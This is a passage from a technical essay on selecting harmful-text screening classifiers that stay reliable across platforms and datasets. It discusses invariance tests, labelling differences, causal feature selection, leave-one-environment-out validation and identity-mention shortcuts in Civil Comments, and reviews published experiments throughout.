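A difference in prevalence between environments can also hide a shortcut. B's flags are right 90% of the time in environment 1, where half of the text is harmful. If 69% of the text in environment 2 were harmful, B's flags would be right 90% of the time there too. A team that checked only the share of correct flags would miss the instability, which would show only in the texts that B lets through. Of those texts, 10% are harmful in environment 1 and 36% would be harmful in environment 2.

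Reweighting is sometimes wrong because it can make an invariant feature fail the test. Suppose a feature marks texts on risky topics, and on two platforms 70% of the marked texts and 10% of the others are harmful. The feature is invariant without any correction. Half of the texts on the first platform are marked, but only a tenth on the second, so 40% of all texts are harmful on the first and 16% on the second. After reweighting to equal classes, 78% of the marked texts are harmful on the first platform and 92% on the second, so the feature fails the test. Wong and colleagues call this kind of difference between platforms invariant covariate shift, because the feature's distribution changes while its relation to the label doesn't.

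The team therefore needs to know why prevalence differs. Reweighting makes sense if a researcher decided how many attacks to put in each dataset, but not if people on the two platforms write about different things. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) supports this with experiments on text classifiers whose training data contained a misleading association. When the label was a cause of the text, classifiers became more robust if training made their outputs independent of the misleading attribute within each class. When the text was a cause of the label, making the outputs independent of the attribute across all texts worked instead.

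### Differences in labelling

In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that P(Y | X) is often stable when the label is a human annotation, so ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding. They assume that annotation is close to deterministic and that all environments share the same annotation process. The second assumption fails for two platforms with different harassment policies.

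Suppose that on both platforms 60% of comments are polite, 30% contain insults and 10% contain threats. Platform 1 counts insults and threats as harassment, and platform 2 counts only threats. If a feature detects insults and threats perfectly, 100% of the comments it flags are harassment on platform 1, but only 25% are on platform 2. A perfect threat detector flags only harassment on both platforms, but a third of the comments it doesn't flag are harassment on platform 1, and none are on platform 2. Both features fail the invariance test, as does the full text of the comments, because the platforms label insults differently.

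A score that ranks threats above insults and insults above polite comments would still have an AUC of 1 on both platforms, and only the threshold would have to differ. The team should therefore keep the score and set the threshold to match the deployment policy. If the policies differ in kind, for instance because one platform exempts quotations and the other exempts jokes, changing the threshold will not reconcile them, and the team has to relabel its examples under one policy.

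Data on American food stamps pose a similar problem. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) mentions that eligibility rules differ by state, so the relation between a household's attributes and whether it receives food stamps differs too. A model that doesn't account for which state's rules apply can't be correct in every state.

Rater noise has a less obvious effect. If raters on one platform flip a random share ρ of the labels, a classifier that is right with probability p agrees with the recorded labels with probability

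p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ = p − ρ(2p − 1).

Label errors lower measured accuracy more for better classifiers. With 15% of the labels flipped, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% has a measured accuracy of 78%, a drop of 12 points. The drop is 7.5 points for a classifier that is right 75% of the time, and zero for one that guesses at random. Choosing classifiers for small gaps between environments would therefore penalize the most accurate one for the raters' mistakes.

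This could even produce B's scores. A classifier that is right 90% of the time everywhere would score 80% in environment 2 if raters had flipped 12.5% of the labels there. But the same noise would have lowered A's score from 75% to about 69%, because random flips shrink every classifier's advantage over chance by the same proportion, here a quarter. A's score didn't drop, which suggests that formatting is the cause. A team with several candidates can make this comparison without new labels, but it works only if the errors are random. Real raters probably make most of their mistakes on borderline comments, which affects some classifiers more than others. A better check is to have one group of raters label a sample from both platforms.

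### Sources with only one class

In a dataset that contains only attacks, P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v) is 1 for every feature f and every value v that occurs. In a dataset that contains only harmless prompts, this probability is 0. The outcome of an invariance test then depends almost entirely on which datasets the team compares, rather than on the feature.

Every feature passes the test between two attack datasets, even one that has nothing to do with harm. Between an attack dataset and a harmless one, a feature fails unless the two datasets have none of its values in common. A perfect detector of harm would meet that condition, but so would a template that appears in every attack and in none of the harmless prompts. Calibration can't distinguish these two features either, because a classifier is calibrated in both datasets only if it gives every attack a 100% probability of harm and every harmless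 prompt 0%, and it can do that by recognizing which dataset a text came from.

If a team builds environments by pairing attack datasets with harmless ones, the result of the invariance test can depend on the pairing. Suppose B misses 10% of the attacks in one dataset and 20% in another, and falsely flags 10% of the prompts in one harmless dataset and 20% in another. If the team pairs the two datasets with 10% error rates and the two with 20% error rates, B is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. With the opposite pairing, it is right 85% of the time in both.

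The team can still use such datasets to compare missed-harm rates across the attack datasets and false-alarm rates across the harmless ones. A large difference within either group suggests instability, but a small one is weak evidence of stability, since all the attack datasets may share a style that the harmless ones lack. To separate harm from style, the team needs harmful and harmless examples from the same source. For instance, it could ask its attack writers to write harmless requests in the same format.

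### Features that vary but still help

Even when labels are consistent and prevalence is equal, a feature whose reliability changes can be worth using. Suppose a team adds the age of the user's account to candidate A, and uses it only to rank texts that A gives the same answer. Texts from new accounts are more often harmful on both platforms, but account age is right 70% of the time on one and 60% on the other, with errors independent of A's. With enough data, the invariance test rejects this feature.

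To see what the cue contributes, take a random harmful text and a random benign one. A flags only the harmful text with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and gives both texts the same answer with probability 0.375. If account age is right with probability q, the combined ranking has

AUC = 0.5625 + 0.375q.

This is 0.825 on the first platform and 0.788 on the second, compared with 0.75 for A alone. The cue helps as long as q is above 50%. It does harm only if old accounts become the more dangerous ones. B is riskier because it relies on its cue alone.

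Account age might help a classifier detect harmful text, even though it doesn't make text harmful, because of something the classifier can't observe, such as an organized harassment campaign that brings in both new accounts and abuse. Reddy and colleagues study this situation, in which a hidden variable affects both the features and the label, and its distribution changes between environments. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. IRM and V-REx make a similar error. Adding a second feature that reflects the hidden variable improves predictions in new environments, even though that feature doesn't cause the outcome.

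Their theory covers two cases, one where all the features are causes of the label and one where all are effects. In both, a predictor's information about the label equals the information its features provide within each environment, minus whatever the predictor doesn't use. A feature can therefore be useful even if its relation to the label varies across environments, though the predictor may need the environment's identity as an input.

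### Causal features on sixteen tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the most extensive test of whether stable features work better in practice. It covers 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset has natural domains, such as groups of survey respondents defined by race in the diabetes task. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some domains and tested them on another.

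For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by consulting existing research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the outcome or that may both affect it and be affected by it. A feature is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it. For diabetes, education and former smoking are causal, obesity and diet are only arguably causal, and high blood pressure is anti-causal.

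They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, tuned the settings on validation data from the training domains, and applied the held-out accuracy rule by choosing the models that were most accurate on those data. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and models with the causal features came last. In seven tasks, models with all the features also lost significantly less accuracy between domains than models with causal features.

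In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This is surprising because models that used only the anti-causal features did no better in the training domains than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods on the eight tasks where they could run them, and none did better on any task than standard models trained with the arguably causal features.

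These counts don't cleanly compare causal features with all features, because the causal sets are often tiny. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt chose 5 causal features out of 7,491. In seven tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the more common class, so they may have lost because they had too little information, not because causal relations failed to carry over. Comparing the arguably causal sets with the full set is fairer, and the difference there can be small. Reddy and colleagues ran XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, on tasks from the same benchmark. Its average accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. A simple neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with the full set (73.3%).

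Nastl and Hardt checked whether their results depended on how they had sorted the features by moving single features in and out of the sets and by trying 500 random subsets per task. Some subsets beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of those subsets lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests. That feature is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't support causal selection.

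An important objection is that these domains may contain no harmful reversal, which would make them misspecified as tests of reliance on shortcuts. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests how much a reversal matters by adding an environment to Colored MNIST. Standard methods still had a wide gap between their worst and typical results when colour was correlated with the label in the usual direction in the added environment, but most of the gap closed when that correlation was reversed.

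The objection is reasonable, but the two tasks in which anti-causal features did extremely badly on their own suggest that some harmful changes did occur. The other features apparently made up for them. Nastl and Hardt also accept the theory behind causal prediction, but in their simulations causal features performed better only after a strong shift. They doubt that such shifts are typical of tabular data, and say that proponents of causal methods should produce real benchmarks where these methods succeed.

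For screening, the difference in subject matter may be more important than the difference between tables and text, because attackers change their prompts to mislead a classifier and people don't change their education to mislead a diabetes classifier. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* advises practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. By that standard, the 16 tasks are better evidence about ordinary changes between user populations than about deliberate evasion.

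Nastl and Hardt suggest that the full set may succeed because the domains are reweighted versions of one another. When the weights depend only on the features, the classifier with the fewest possible errors in one domain also has the fewest in the others, so a team should approximate it as well as it can. Weights that depend on the label can change the best answer, as happened for A's flags when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

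Reddy and colleagues instead attribute the result to hidden variables. As evidence, they estimate how much P(Y | X) differs between domains in eight of the tasks, measured as the information that the domain provides about the label. The estimate is about 2 in seven of these tasks, but a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information, so these numbers can't be right as they stand. Hidden variables are a plausible explanation for welfare rules that differ by state, but the estimates add little support.

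### When the shift is large enough

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask when knowing which features are invariant helps a team that also has a few labelled examples from deployment. They say ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks because the available environments usually don't identify the invariant features, and because a model restricted to those features may predict poorly.

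One of their examples shows how the size of a shift decides the matter. An outcome Y has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two effects, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise.

Each noise term has variance 1. In deployment, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each shift by an amount t, while X₄ keeps its relation to Y. A model with all four features in effect averages three estimates of Y, namely X₁ + X₂, X₃ and X₄. Averaging reduces the error variance to 1/3, but the shift in X₃ moves the prediction by t/3. The shifts in X₁ and X₂ do no damage because Y moves with them. The expected squared errors in deployment are

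- causes only: 1
- causes and the stable effect X₄: 1/2
- all features: 1/3 + t²/9.

The full model is the best of the three until t reaches about 1.22, and it beats the causes-only model until t reaches about 2.45. An invariance test would reject the full set of features for any t above zero. The best stable set would also be hard to find with such a test. If the team has two training environments that differ only in X₁, Peters and colleagues' method for finding causes returns only X₁, and a model with X₁ alone gets arbitrarily bad as t grows.

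A team with labelled examples from deployment can use them to choose between the candidate models. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in expected squared error between the best candidate and the next. With fewer, no method can reliably exploit the best candidate. Keeping the candidate with the lowest measured error may require a number proportional to 1/Δ², so they propose a procedure that repeatedly combines the candidates and discards those too far from the combination. Large shifts make the choice easier because an unstable model's error grows with t², so a few examples are enough to detect it.

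These results assume linear regression with bounded variables, plentiful training data, and at least as many deployment labels as features. A screening team usually has no deployment labels when it chooses a classifier. It may get some soon after launch, and the same reasoning then applies roughly to A and B. If formatting has reversed for everyone and B is right only 10% of the time, ten labelled texts will almost always be enough to show it. If B is still right 80% of the time, the team needs more than 500 labelled texts to distinguish it from A. If only attackers have changed their formatting, the team needs labelled harmful texts, which are very rare in a random sample of live prompts.

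### When ordinary training finds the stable relation

In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) try to explain why ERM did so well in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. They prove that ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives an invariant predictor if the causal relation between features and outcome is linear and neither the environment nor any other variable alters it. This rules out hidden common causes and requires the features to include every direct cause of the outcome. Zheng and Teng concede that few real datasets meet these conditions.

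Their own example suggests that the assumption has to be stricter still. A feature z₁ causes the outcome, with noise of variance b, and the outcome causes a second feature z₂, with noise of variance c. If the true coefficient of z₁ is γ, ERM gives z₁ a weight of γc/(b + c) and z₂ a weight of b/(b + c). With equal variances, half of its prediction comes from z₂, the effect. The same formula explains why the regression in the example by Arjovsky and colleagues gave the cause almost no weight. ERM matches the invariant predictor only if the effect is absent or so noisy that it adds almost nothing to the prediction.

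Zheng and Teng argue that larger differences between training environments bring ERM closer to the invariant predictor. In their simulation, b is 1, and c takes the values 1 to 3 in one dataset and 1 to 30 in another. By their formula, the share of γ that ERM recovers rises from 64% to 90%. But a single environment with c = 9 would also give 90%. The improvement comes from the noise in z₂, which makes the shortcut less useful.

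Zheng and Teng also state general bounds in which error falls as the shift grows. As written, these bounds apply to any estimate, even one that gets every label wrong, so they must depend on some further condition. Their experiment on Colored MNIST is more informative. When colour disagreed with the label in 10% of images in one training environment and 20% in the other, ERM correctly classified 28.3% of test images with reversed colours. When they raised the 20% to 50%, ERM's test accuracy rose to 49.5%, still well below the 64.5% of a model trained on grey images.

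This change made the environments more different, but it also lowered the pooled accuracy of colour from 85% to 70%, below the 75% that a classifier can get from shape. Using colour therefore did less to reduce the training error that ERM minimises. A screening team can get the same effect without an invariance penalty by adding training data in which formatting is uninformative.

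## Validation on environments left out of training

A team can also test how classifiers do on an unfamiliar source by leaving all the data from one of its own sources out of training. It then picks the most accurate candidate, as it would with held-out accuracy, but measures accuracy on the source it left out. This rule falls between choosing by stability and choosing by ordinary held-out accuracy.

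### The procedure

Suppose a team has m environments and several training recipes, where a recipe is a network design, a training method and its settings. For each recipe r, the team:

1. trains a classifier on every environment except e
2. measures that classifier's accuracy on e
3. repeats both steps until each environment has been left out once
4. averages the m accuracies.

The score is therefore

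S(r) = (1/m) Σₑ accₑ(hᵣ,₋ₑ),

where hᵣ,₋ₑ is the classifier that recipe r produces without environment e. A cautious team can use the lowest of the m accuracies instead of the average. It then retrains the best-scoring recipe on all m environments and deploys the result. Many papers call this leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, and "leave-one-dataset-out" is the usual name in work on prompt classifiers.

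The validation score measures how well the training procedure works on a new environment. The classifier that the team deploys has trained on every environment, so none is left to test it on. A team choosing among finished classifiers that it can't retrain has to find an environment that none of them trained on. If a classifier was bought from a vendor, it may be hard to establish which environments it trained on.

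This rule rewards accuracy, unlike an invariance test. A classifier that guesses at random gets a left-out score of 50%, which is lower than that of any decent classifier. But relying on a shortcut greatly lowers a classifier's left-out score only if the shortcut fails in at least one of the team's environments.

### Candidates A and B again

Assume for now that B follows formatting the same way regardless of its training data. Its left-out accuracy is then 90% on environment 1 and 80% on environment 2, an average of 85%. A gets 75% on both, so the team picks B whether it compares average or worst-case accuracy. The 10-point gap that made B fail the invariance test doesn't count against it here.

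Adding a third environment, in which formatting gives the right label 10% of the time, lowers B's average accuracy to 60% and its worst to 10%, so A does better on both measures.

If the team has many ordinary environments, B can still have the higher average accuracy despite a break in one environment. Suppose B averages 85% on k ordinary environments and gets 10% on one more. Its overall average is (85k + 10)/(k + 1), which is below A's 75% only if k is 6 or less. If formatting is merely uninformative in the extra environment, so that B gets 50% there, A has the higher average only if k is 2 or less. These thresholds correspond to the earlier break-even probabilities of 13% and 29%, because an equal-weighted average treats each environment as equally likely to resemble deployment. If the team compares minimum accuracies instead, one environment with a break is enough for A to win, however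 many others there are.

A real recipe may learn different rules from different training sets. Suppose a recipe uses whichever cue, formatting or meaning, is right more often in its pooled training data. When environment 1 or 2 is left out, formatting is right at most 50% of the time in the pooled data, so the recipe learns to use meaning and gets 75% on the left-out environment. When environment 3 is left out, the recipe learns to use formatting and gets 10% on environment 3. The average left-out score is 53%. But when the team retrains the recipe on all three environments, formatting is right only 60% of the time in the pooled data, so the final classifier uses meaning and is right 75% of the time in every environment. The left-out average was 22 points too low because leaving out environment 3 removed the data that made meaning the better cue.

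### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the best-known experiment on selection rules of this kind in 2020, when they introduced DomainBed. Researchers still cite it, though it is old and covers only image classification. They argued that many earlier papers had compared training methods without choosing their settings in the same way, or without describing how they chose them. Some papers might have used the test data to choose settings. A difference in tuning could then be mistaken for a difference between methods, so they recommended that anyone who proposes a training method also specify how to choose its settings.

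They compared three ways of choosing:

- Pooled validation, the held-out accuracy rule, uses a random part of each training environment. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-out validation uses the procedure above. It assumes that the training and test environments are draws from one population of environments.
- Test-environment validation uses labelled data from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an "oracle" method and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark.

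The oracle method limits access to labelled test data because a researcher with unlimited access could train on them. Each training method could be evaluated on the test environment 20 times, once per combination of settings, and couldn't use it to decide when to stop training. The oracle results may therefore be too high because the method uses test data, or too low because that use is limited.

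The experiment covered nine training methods and seven datasets. For every dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the rest with 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the study three times with new random choices, including new settings, so that their error margins would account for luck in the search for settings. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

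| Data used for selection | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Left-out training environments | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three validation rules. Leave-one-out validation gave worse results than pooled validation, even though it is designed for new environments, but most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 69.5% with pooled validation and 68.7% with leave-one-out, so this experiment is only weak evidence against leave-one-out validation. IRM's small lead in the last row also comes from Colored MNIST, and IRM is 1.8 points behind ERM on the other six datasets.

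Leave-one-out validation works awkwardly on Colored MNIST, which has only three environments. Holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves a single environment for training, so a penalty for differences between environments has no effect. If the two environments left after the test one is removed are those where colour gives the right label 80% and 10% of the time, a network that learns colour well from either will do terribly on the other. The best-scoring settings may therefore be those that barely learn anything. If the final networks then guessed at random in two of the three tests and got 10% in the third, they would average 37%, close to the 34.2% and 36.3% in the table. This explanation fits the results, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't give it.

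### Whether test data may guide the choice

ERM's 52% accuracy on Colored MNIST with pooled validation is near chance only because it averages very unequal results. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) gives the accuracy for each hidden environment. ERM gets 71.7% when colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in the hidden environment, 72.9% when it does so 80% of the time, and 10.0% when it does so 10% of the time. The recipe described above, which uses whichever cue works better in training, would get 75%, 75% and 10%.

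Fishr is their own training method, which penalizes differences between environments in how much the gradient of the loss varies from example to example. Its results, like those of other methods, depend heavily on which data guide the choice of settings. These are the accuracies on the environment where colour is right 10% of the time:

| Data used for selection | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
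| Pooled training environments | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Test environment | 28.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 58.9% |

The three invariance methods can produce networks that mostly ignore colour, but pooled validation never selects them. Ramé and colleagues explain that a model that relies on a shortcut may beat an invariant one whenever the shortcut is the better predictor in training. They add that selection by held-out accuracy tends to favour weak penalties because of underspecification. They mention a possible replacement for held-out accuracy, calibration in the training environments, which Wald and colleagues proposed.

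They also defend selection with data from the test environment as more realistic, arguing that nobody would deploy a classifier without first checking it on some labeled samples from the new environment. They therefore use this method for their main results, in which Fishr averages 70.8% on DomainBed and ERM averages 68.7%. Three quarters of that 2.1-point lead comes from Colored MNIST. With pooled validation, the lead shrinks to half a point.

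Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) disagree with Ramé and colleagues. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, they argue that assuming access to the test environment during selection is unrealistic. They are mostly right about screening, because harmful prompts are usually too rare for a small labelled sample of live traffic to contain any. A team also can't label attacks that nobody has tried yet. Ramé and colleagues' argument works better for a platform where abuse is common and moderators already label part of the traffic.

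As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues set aside one environment solely for model selection. One task was to predict from hospital records whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, with US regions as environments. To create a shortcut, they added a feature that copied the label with error rates of 0%, 10% and 20% in the three training regions, 50% in the selection region and 90% in the test region.

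With settings chosen by pooled validation, ERM had an AUC of 0.305 in the test region, much worse than guessing. Choosing settings on the separate environment instead raised its AUC to 0.678. Replacing ERM with the best of seven specialized methods while keeping pooled validation raised the AUC only to 0.400. In this experiment, better selection data helped much more than a better training method, which is encouraging for a team that can only choose among candidate models. Better selection data didn't solve the problem, however, since a model trained without the added feature had an AUC of about 0.87.

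The benefit also depends on the training data having a strong shortcut that the selection environment weakens. When the copied label was wrong 20% to 40% of the time in training, ERM's AUC was almost the same either way (0.694 and 0.697). With the separate environment, it was slightly lower on the unmodified records (0.871 against 0.879) and lower on chest X-rays (0.845 against 0.862). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the selection environment a shortcut strength between those of the training and test regions, so its success was to be expected. A screening team could select a classifier in the same way, using the environment with randomized formatting described earlier.

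### Combining accuracy with stability

If none of the environments contains a break, a team can still give some weight to smaller differences between them. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, choose the model f with the highest value of

Acc(f) − r₀V(f),

where Acc(f) is accuracy on pooled validation data and V(f) measures variation between environments. To compute V(f), they take each of the network's internal features and compare its distribution within a class between every pair of environments. They record the largest difference for each feature and average over the features. The difference is the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap.

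Ye and colleagues subtract V(f) because of a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do in its worst possible environment than in its worst available one. The limit depends on an "expansion function", which gives the most a feature could vary across all possible environments, given how much it varies across the available ones. In Colored MNIST, colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the third. The function therefore multiplies variation by 8, because the full range is 80 points and the training range is 10. The theorem assumes that if an informative feature doesn't vary across the available environments, it doesn't vary elsewhere. A shortcut that every source shares violates this assumption, and Ye and colleagues give such a case as an example of a problem that no method can solve from the data.

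A team doesn't know its expansion function, so it can't calculate the right weight r₀. Ye and colleagues instead set the weight to the standard deviation of accuracy divided by the standard deviation of variation, among candidates whose validation accuracy is within 10 points of the best. This puts accuracy and variation on the same scale.

It also makes the choice depend on which other candidates are in the pool. A and B have accuracies of 0.75 and 0.85 and variations of 0 and 0.10, so the estimated weight r₀ is 1 and both score 0.75. With only two candidates, this weight always produces a tie if one is more accurate and the other more stable. If the team adds a third candidate that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, r₀ falls to 0.5 and B wins. If the third candidate is instead right 76% and 74% of the time, r₀ rises to about 1.09 and A wins. Neither of these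 third candidates could win itself, and neither provides any information about deployment.

The rule did somewhat better than accuracy alone. Ye and colleagues trained 200 networks for each of 12 test environments from three image datasets, using ERM and four other methods. Choosing networks by the rule instead of by accuracy alone raised average test accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS, from 67.1% to 68.1% on Office-Home and from 75.7% to 76.3% on VLCS. The rule picked a better network in nine of the 12 environments, a worse one in one, and the same one in two. More than half of the total gain came from two environments, and the comparison has no error bars, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

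Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, propose a similar rule that minimizes

β(1 − α) × classification loss + α × discrepancy between environments.

They set α to 0.2 by hand because they consider classification more important, and β to 1 because the two terms were usually of similar size. They report that values of α from 0.1 to 0.3 work about equally well. Before applying the formula, they rank the candidates by validation loss and keep only those between the 5th and 50th percentiles. This discards the 5% with the lowest loss as well as the worse half, because they argue that an extremely low loss comes with a larger discrepancy. Their proof of this trade-off concerns the discrepancy between known and unknown environments, but the rule has to use the discrepancy among known ones.

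Lyu and colleagues tested the rule with 12 training methods. It selected a more accurate network than pooled validation for seven methods on PACS, eight on VLCS and nine on Colored MNIST. These counts overstate the rule's advantage. On PACS, average accuracy over the 12 methods fell from 84.4% to 84.0% because the losses were larger than the gains. On VLCS, it rose from 78.0% to 78.5%. On Colored MNIST, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed in the test environment, the selected networks still had accuracies of only 9.7% to 15.6%.

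The poor result on Colored MNIST probably comes from how they measure discrepancy. They compare the overall distribution of a network's features between environments, without separating the classes. About half of the images are red in every environment, so a network that detects colour perfectly shows almost no discrepancy. Ramé and colleagues make the same criticism of training methods that match features without regard to the label. In the running example, neither A's nor B's flagging rate changes between environments, so both have zero discrepancy in their answers, and the formula favours B for any α below 1. Ye and colleagues' measure would detect B's instability because it compares distributions within each class.

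Lyu and colleagues say they have no automatic way to set α and β and expect the best values to differ between datasets.

### Training runs, few environments and optimistic scores

Leave-one-out validation multiplies the number of training runs by the number of environments. With five environments and 20 recipes, a team needs 100 runs and a final retraining, compared with 20 runs for pooled validation. The extra runs take little compute if the classifier is a small probe on a language model's activations, but a lot if it is a fine-tuned language model. Zhang and colleagues use a single selection environment, which requires only one run per recipe but makes the choice of recipe depend entirely on that environment.

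Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, try to avoid the trial runs. They resample existing datasets, including Civil Comments, to create many small ones with known kinds and amounts of shift. They then train a model to predict from a dataset's characteristics which of five training methods will suit it. They report that following these predictions gives significantly lower error on the worst group of examples than always using the same method. The characteristics include how strongly a suspected shortcut agrees with the label, so a team has to know or estimate that first. The model only predicts which training method to use, so it can't help a team choose between two classifiers that are already trained.

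Having few environments is a harder problem than the computation needed for training. If environments are draws from a population, which is the assumption behind averaging, each one counts as a single observation, however many examples it contains. B's accuracies of 90%, 80% and 10% average 60%, with a standard error of about 25 points. A's 15-point advantage is well within that error, and labelling another million examples from the same three environments wouldn't reduce the error. Using the minimum doesn't avoid the problem, because it depends on a single environment, which may be the one with the worst labels.

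The winning recipe's score is also too high on average, as it is with held-out accuracy. If 20 recipes are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be about 5.6 points too high on average, or about 7.5 points with 100 recipes. The bias may be smaller in practice because a hard environment lowers every recipe's score, and shared errors don't affect the ranking. But a team that chooses a classifier by its left-out accuracy shouldn't report that number as the classifier's expected accuracy on new sources.

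A fair estimate of accuracy in a new environment must come from an environment that played no part in choosing the classifier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore keep the test environment out of both training and selection, except in their oracle method. For that method, they select on 20% of the test environment's data and report accuracy on the rest, so they use the same environment for both steps, though not the same examples. They also mention a technique from differential privacy that makes it safer to reuse validation data by adding random noise to each accuracy before researchers see it.

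A team can get the same kind of estimate by repeating the whole selection with each environment held out in turn. With five environments, this requires training every recipe on each of the ten possible sets of three environments as well as the five sets of four, so 20 recipes take 300 runs instead of 100. Reserving one environment and testing only the chosen classifier on it, once, takes fewer runs. If the team dislikes the result and tries more recipes, the reserved environment has become part of the selection, and the team needs another one for its final estimate.

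## Evidence from comment moderation

Most of the experiments below use Civil Comments, a dataset with a well-documented shortcut. Comments in it that mention certain demographic groups are more often toxic than other comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity.

### Identity mentions as a shortcut

Civil Comments was a company that hosted comment sections for news sites. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that the company released 1.8 million comments when it closed in 2017, and that ten or more annotators then rated the toxicity of each. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) dates the comments to 2015–2017. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, turned them into a test set for bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan,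 Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. For 450,000 of the comments, annotators also recorded which identities the text mentions.

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) report that roughly 28% of comments about Black people are toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. The odds of toxicity are therefore about three times as high for comments that mention Black people as for comments overall, though most of the comments that mention them are harmless. Borkan and colleagues suggest that such associations could come from who comments on a site, annotators' biases, or how comments were selected for labeling.

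The *WILDS* (2020) benchmark collection measures reliance on this shortcut by worst-group accuracy. It splits the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, and reports the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups. The problem still appears in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), where a classifier was right on only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments that mention the identity "black".

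A poor result in one group can partly reflect the choice of threshold, so Borkan and colleagues propose measures that don't use one. The most relevant here is the probability that a toxic comment that doesn't mention a given identity scores above a non-toxic comment that does. If this probability is low, no single threshold will separate the two kinds of comment well.

### A constructed reversal

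Adragna and colleagues adapted the Colored MNIST test to comments, with identity mentions in place of colour. They ran it separately for four identities: Black, Muslim, LGBTQ and "neurodiverse", which covers mental illness and intellectual disability. They sampled comments so that half of each environment was toxic and half mentioned the identity. Comments were either toxic with a mention or non-toxic without one in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment, the same percentages as for candidate B.

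They then trained a logistic regression on fixed sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a comment's content), once with ERM and once with the IRMv1 penalty.

| Identity | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
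| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

The first two columns give accuracy on held-out comments. After the reversal, IRM was more accurate than ERM for three identities, but it was far from invariant. Adragna and colleagues estimated what a classifier that ignored identity could achieve by training one on comments that mention no identity. Its accuracy was 80.3%. For the three identities where IRM helped, it closed between a fifth and a third of the gap between ERM's accuracy and 80.3%.

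They also measured fairness by the equalized-odds gap, which averages the differences in false-alarm rate and missed-harm rate between comments with and without the mention. For Black identity, the gap fell from 49.6 points with ERM to 29.8 with IRM. This is nearly the same finding as the accuracy result, because in environments balanced like these, a fixed classifier's accuracy must fall by 0.75 times the gap when agreement between mention and label falls from 85% to 10%. That predicts drops of 37 and 22 points, and the table shows 37.1 and 22.5.

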